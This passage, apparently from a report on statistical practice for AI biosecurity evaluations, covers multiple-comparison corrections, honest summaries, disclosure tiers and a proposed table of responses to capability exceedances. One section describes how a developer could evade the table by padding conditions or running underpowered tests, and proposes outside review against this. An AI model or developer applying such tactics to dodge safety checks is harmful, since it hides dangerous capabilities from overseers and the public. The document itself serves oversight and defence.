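| Q | −16 | −9.6 | Under 1% | Ruled out |
| R | −18 | −10.6 | Under 1% | Ruled out |
| S | −21 | −12.1 | Under 1% | Ruled out |
| T | −24 | −13.6 | Under 1% | Ruled out |

The report uses a lenient correction to choose which results to retest and a strict one, Holm's method, for the public claim that the model beats experts on at least one test. The specimen plan named only the lenient correction, so it would have to name Holm's method as well.

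The report includes condition U because dropping a condition can change the results of the others. A and B would still have passed the screening correction in a family of 21 if U had shown no lead, and C would have passed too if U had shown a very large lead. A reader who knows that U existed can ask who dropped it and what results they had seen before doing so.

The Frontier Model Forum thinks preregistration is sometimes undesirable because evaluators often discover faults in a test only once they run it. Evaluators can still fix these faults, as long as they list and date each fix in the report's entry for changes.

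Most people will read only the summary, and a summary can mislead without containing a false word. Here is a misleading one:

> "Across twenty conditions, the model scored 3 points below experts on average, and only one of its leads was significant after correction."

Every number in it is right. But the average has no bearing on whether the model is dangerous in one condition, and "only one" suggests that the other leads have gone away. An accurate summary is longer:

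> "The model probably leads experts in condition A, by about 13 points after allowing for luck, and may lead in B and C. We can't yet rule out a lead above our 10-point margin in eleven of the twenty conditions, so we have restricted access until we retest A, B and C."

### What can stay secret

The completed report refers to conditions by letter and describes no tasks, so a developer could publish nearly all of it while withholding the tasks, the prompts and the key that links letters to topics.

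The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into three tiers. The public gets the research question, general field, participants' backgrounds, method of analysis, main findings and limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, also get full threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation. Exploitable weaknesses, training data and private test sets go only to people who need them to protect the model or run the tests. Developers can share a weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a preset time such as twelve months.

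For many items, the tier can depend on the result. For example, if a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer might publish only the overall risk level. Although reasonable for any single result, this practice would, across many reports, give the public full details of the dull results and hardly any of the striking ones. A developer can avoid that bias by always publishing the number of conditions, the classes and the decision in the same form. The Frontier Model Forum also reports that some experts think a claim that a model lacks a capability calls for more openness than other claims.

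Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, would accept a lower minimum for public disclosure. A developer would say publicly whether the model had crossed each threshold and give the full methods and results to a government AI institute, which would write a public summary. Sharing the details confidentially is a good idea, but the developer would report "not crossed" both for a model with no lead anywhere and for the model in the running example. The result also depends heavily on where the threshold is set. When Bowen and colleagues tested four models on chemistry questions, two would have exceeded a 60% threshold and none an 80% threshold.

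Someone outside the company should see whatever the public can't. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer loses no marks for leaving out sensitive details if an independent party has seen them and vouches for them in the report. Government institutes and specialist testers can do this. SecureBio, for example, has published reports on its pre-release tests independently of the developers. In the running example, the outside reviewer should get the plan, the tasks, the transcripts, the key to the letters and whatever remains of condition U.

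### A proposed response to each pattern

The next table is a new proposal and doesn't come from any developer's or regulator's rules. Interim safeguards are temporary measures, such as a topic filter, low usage limits or access only for vetted users.

| Pattern | Response | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| An isolated nominal exceedance that fails correction and has a low pooled chance of exceeding the margin | List it and retest it by a set date | None |
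| A condition that passes correction or has a high pooled chance of exceeding the margin | Interim safeguards, and a larger retest before wider release | A, B and C |
| Several exceedances in one domain | Check for shared errors, then judge the domain as a whole | None yet; A to D are a possible case |
| A lead on a critical step that is again above the margin in a retest | Treat the capability threshold as crossed | None before the retest |
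| Any condition that the evaluator hasn't ruled out | Make no claim that the model lacks the capability | A to K |

**An isolated nominal exceedance** is weak evidence, but ignoring it would be a mistake, because its status can depend on other results in the table. If the developer had never tested condition A, B and C would fail the 20% correction with exactly the same scores, and their chances of exceeding the margin would fall from 43% and 35% to about 13% and 9%. It would be odd to restrict the model over B and C when A was tested but disregard them when it wasn't.

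The retest needs a deadline because the developer has little reason to hurry. If there is no result by then, the developer should apply interim safeguards as though the condition had passed correction.

**Passing correction or having a high pooled chance** is enough. A result doesn't need both, because corrected tests often miss real leads that are rare and isolated, and pooled estimates can shrink an exceptional condition too far.

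The Frontier Model Forum treats a model that has passed every test of a barrier to harm as needing either precautionary safeguards or further assessment. The proposal requires both, since people could misuse the model during the retest.

The difficult part is deciding what counts as a high chance. The specimen plan's bar of 30% implies that missing a danger is only about 2.3 times as bad as a needless restriction. If missing a danger were 20 times as bad, the bar would fall to about 5%, and D to G would meet it too. If the developer has already restricted the whole model because of A, the main extra cost is the human attempts for four more retests, about $160,000 at $200 per attempt.

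**A cluster in one domain.** If a model leads in several related conditions, judging each one separately wastes evidence. But a shared fault can also produce a cluster, so the evaluator has to check for such a fault first. Suppose the plan had grouped conditions A to D as one topic in advance. Their average lead is 19 points, with a standard error of 5 if each condition has its own human attempts. A one-sided test of whether the lead exceeds the 10-point margin then gives a p-value of 0.036. If all four conditions shared the same 50 human attempts, the standard error would be 7.9 and the p-value 0.13, so the same scores would no longer show that the domain is above the margin.

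In the completed report, the link between A and D is exploratory, so it doesn't count as a cluster yet. The retest can include new conditions that use the same software tool, and its plan can name them as a group.

**A replicated lead on a critical step.** A step is critical if a plausible attacker can't do it without the model. The plan should list these steps. The lead should be statistically significant and at least as large as the margin in the retest data alone. With 200 attempts per side, a model with no true lead would meet this standard about 2% of the time, and one with a true lead of 20 points would meet it 98% of the time.

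This is slightly stricter than the specimen plan, under which any significant lead would trigger action. With 200 attempts per side, a lead of 8.2 points would be enough under that plan, instead of 10, and in a much larger retest a far smaller lead could be enough.

A score on a computer-based task, even a replicated one, doesn't prove that the model would help anyone cause harm. An uplift study would be better evidence, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that large studies of this kind can take months. The developer can apply the stronger safeguards now and relax them if the study is reassuring.

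For conditions that the evaluator hasn't ruled out, the developer can still say that it measured no lead above the margin in D to K, provided that it gives the intervals, but it can't say that the model lacks the capability. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise want an equivalence test before any claim of safety in uplift studies.

When an evaluator rules out a condition, that finding applies only to the set-up tested. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent combined with specialised biological software may have capabilities that aren't apparent when evaluators test either one alone. The result for condition T might be very different with such a tool attached.

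### Could a developer get around the table?

A developer that wanted to avoid restrictions could pad the evaluation with conditions in which the model does worse than the human baseline. Suppose it added 88 conditions in which the model's true score was 5 points below the baseline. Condition A would then usually fail the 20% correction, and its pooled chance of exceeding the margin would fall from 65% to less than 1%. A would no longer trigger interim safeguards, even though its own results had not changed. However, adding conditions does not affect uncorrected results, so A would still be a nominal exceedance, which the developer would have to list and retest.

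Padding the list of conditions would cost about $880,000 if each new condition had its own 50 human attempts, but very little if all the new conditions shared one human score. An outside reviewer should therefore approve the list, and the groups for pooling, before testing starts. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes run a secure preregistration service with independent review of each study's methods, and such a service would suit this purpose.

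A developer could also avoid exceedances by running very small tests. With ten attempts per side instead of 50, the chance of detecting a true lead of 20 points in one condition would drop from 64% to 23%. But the intervals would be so wide that the evaluator could rule out a condition only if the model trailed by about 27 points, so the developer could hardly ever claim that its model was safe.

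The proposal is weaker against a developer that sets a generous margin or calls few steps critical, and statistics can't settle either choice. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most developers separate their assessment teams from the teams that build the models, and that some also separate assessors from the final decision-makers. This helps, but they all still work for the same company.

### Cost and delay

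Testing a harmless model this way imposes a moderate burden. If the model and the experts were equally good in all twenty conditions, the evaluation would produce one nominal exceedance on average, and retesting it would cost $40,000 in human attempts, compared with $200,000 for the first round. About one such evaluation in five would produce a result that passed the 20% correction and led to interim safeguards. A developer with four new models a year would therefore impose nearly one needless restriction a year on average. These restrictions would burden legitimate users, but the burden is tolerable if each restriction lasts weeks and covers only the topic in question.

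Delay is the bigger problem. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that testing a model near a threshold for specific dangerous skills takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something needs a closer look. Retesting A, B and C takes 600 human attempts, which would be hard to collect in that time. Unless the developer had collected them in advance, the interim safeguards would last longer, and staff would come under pressure to accept an early result as good enough.

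*STREAM (ChemBio)* requires a report to say how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. Outsiders could then tell whether there was time for a retest. While a developer waits for retests, it can release the model in stages, starting with trusted partners or low usage limits. But if it plans to publish the model's weights, it has to finish every retest in the table before release, including those of isolated nominal exceedances.

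The results should also have an expiry date. People often find better prompts and tools within months of a release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers treat an assessment as valid for a limited time or leave a margin for later gains. Condition L in the running example needs this precaution most, because its upper limit is 8.45 points and a better prompt that added only 2 points to the model's score would move the condition from ruled out to unresolved.
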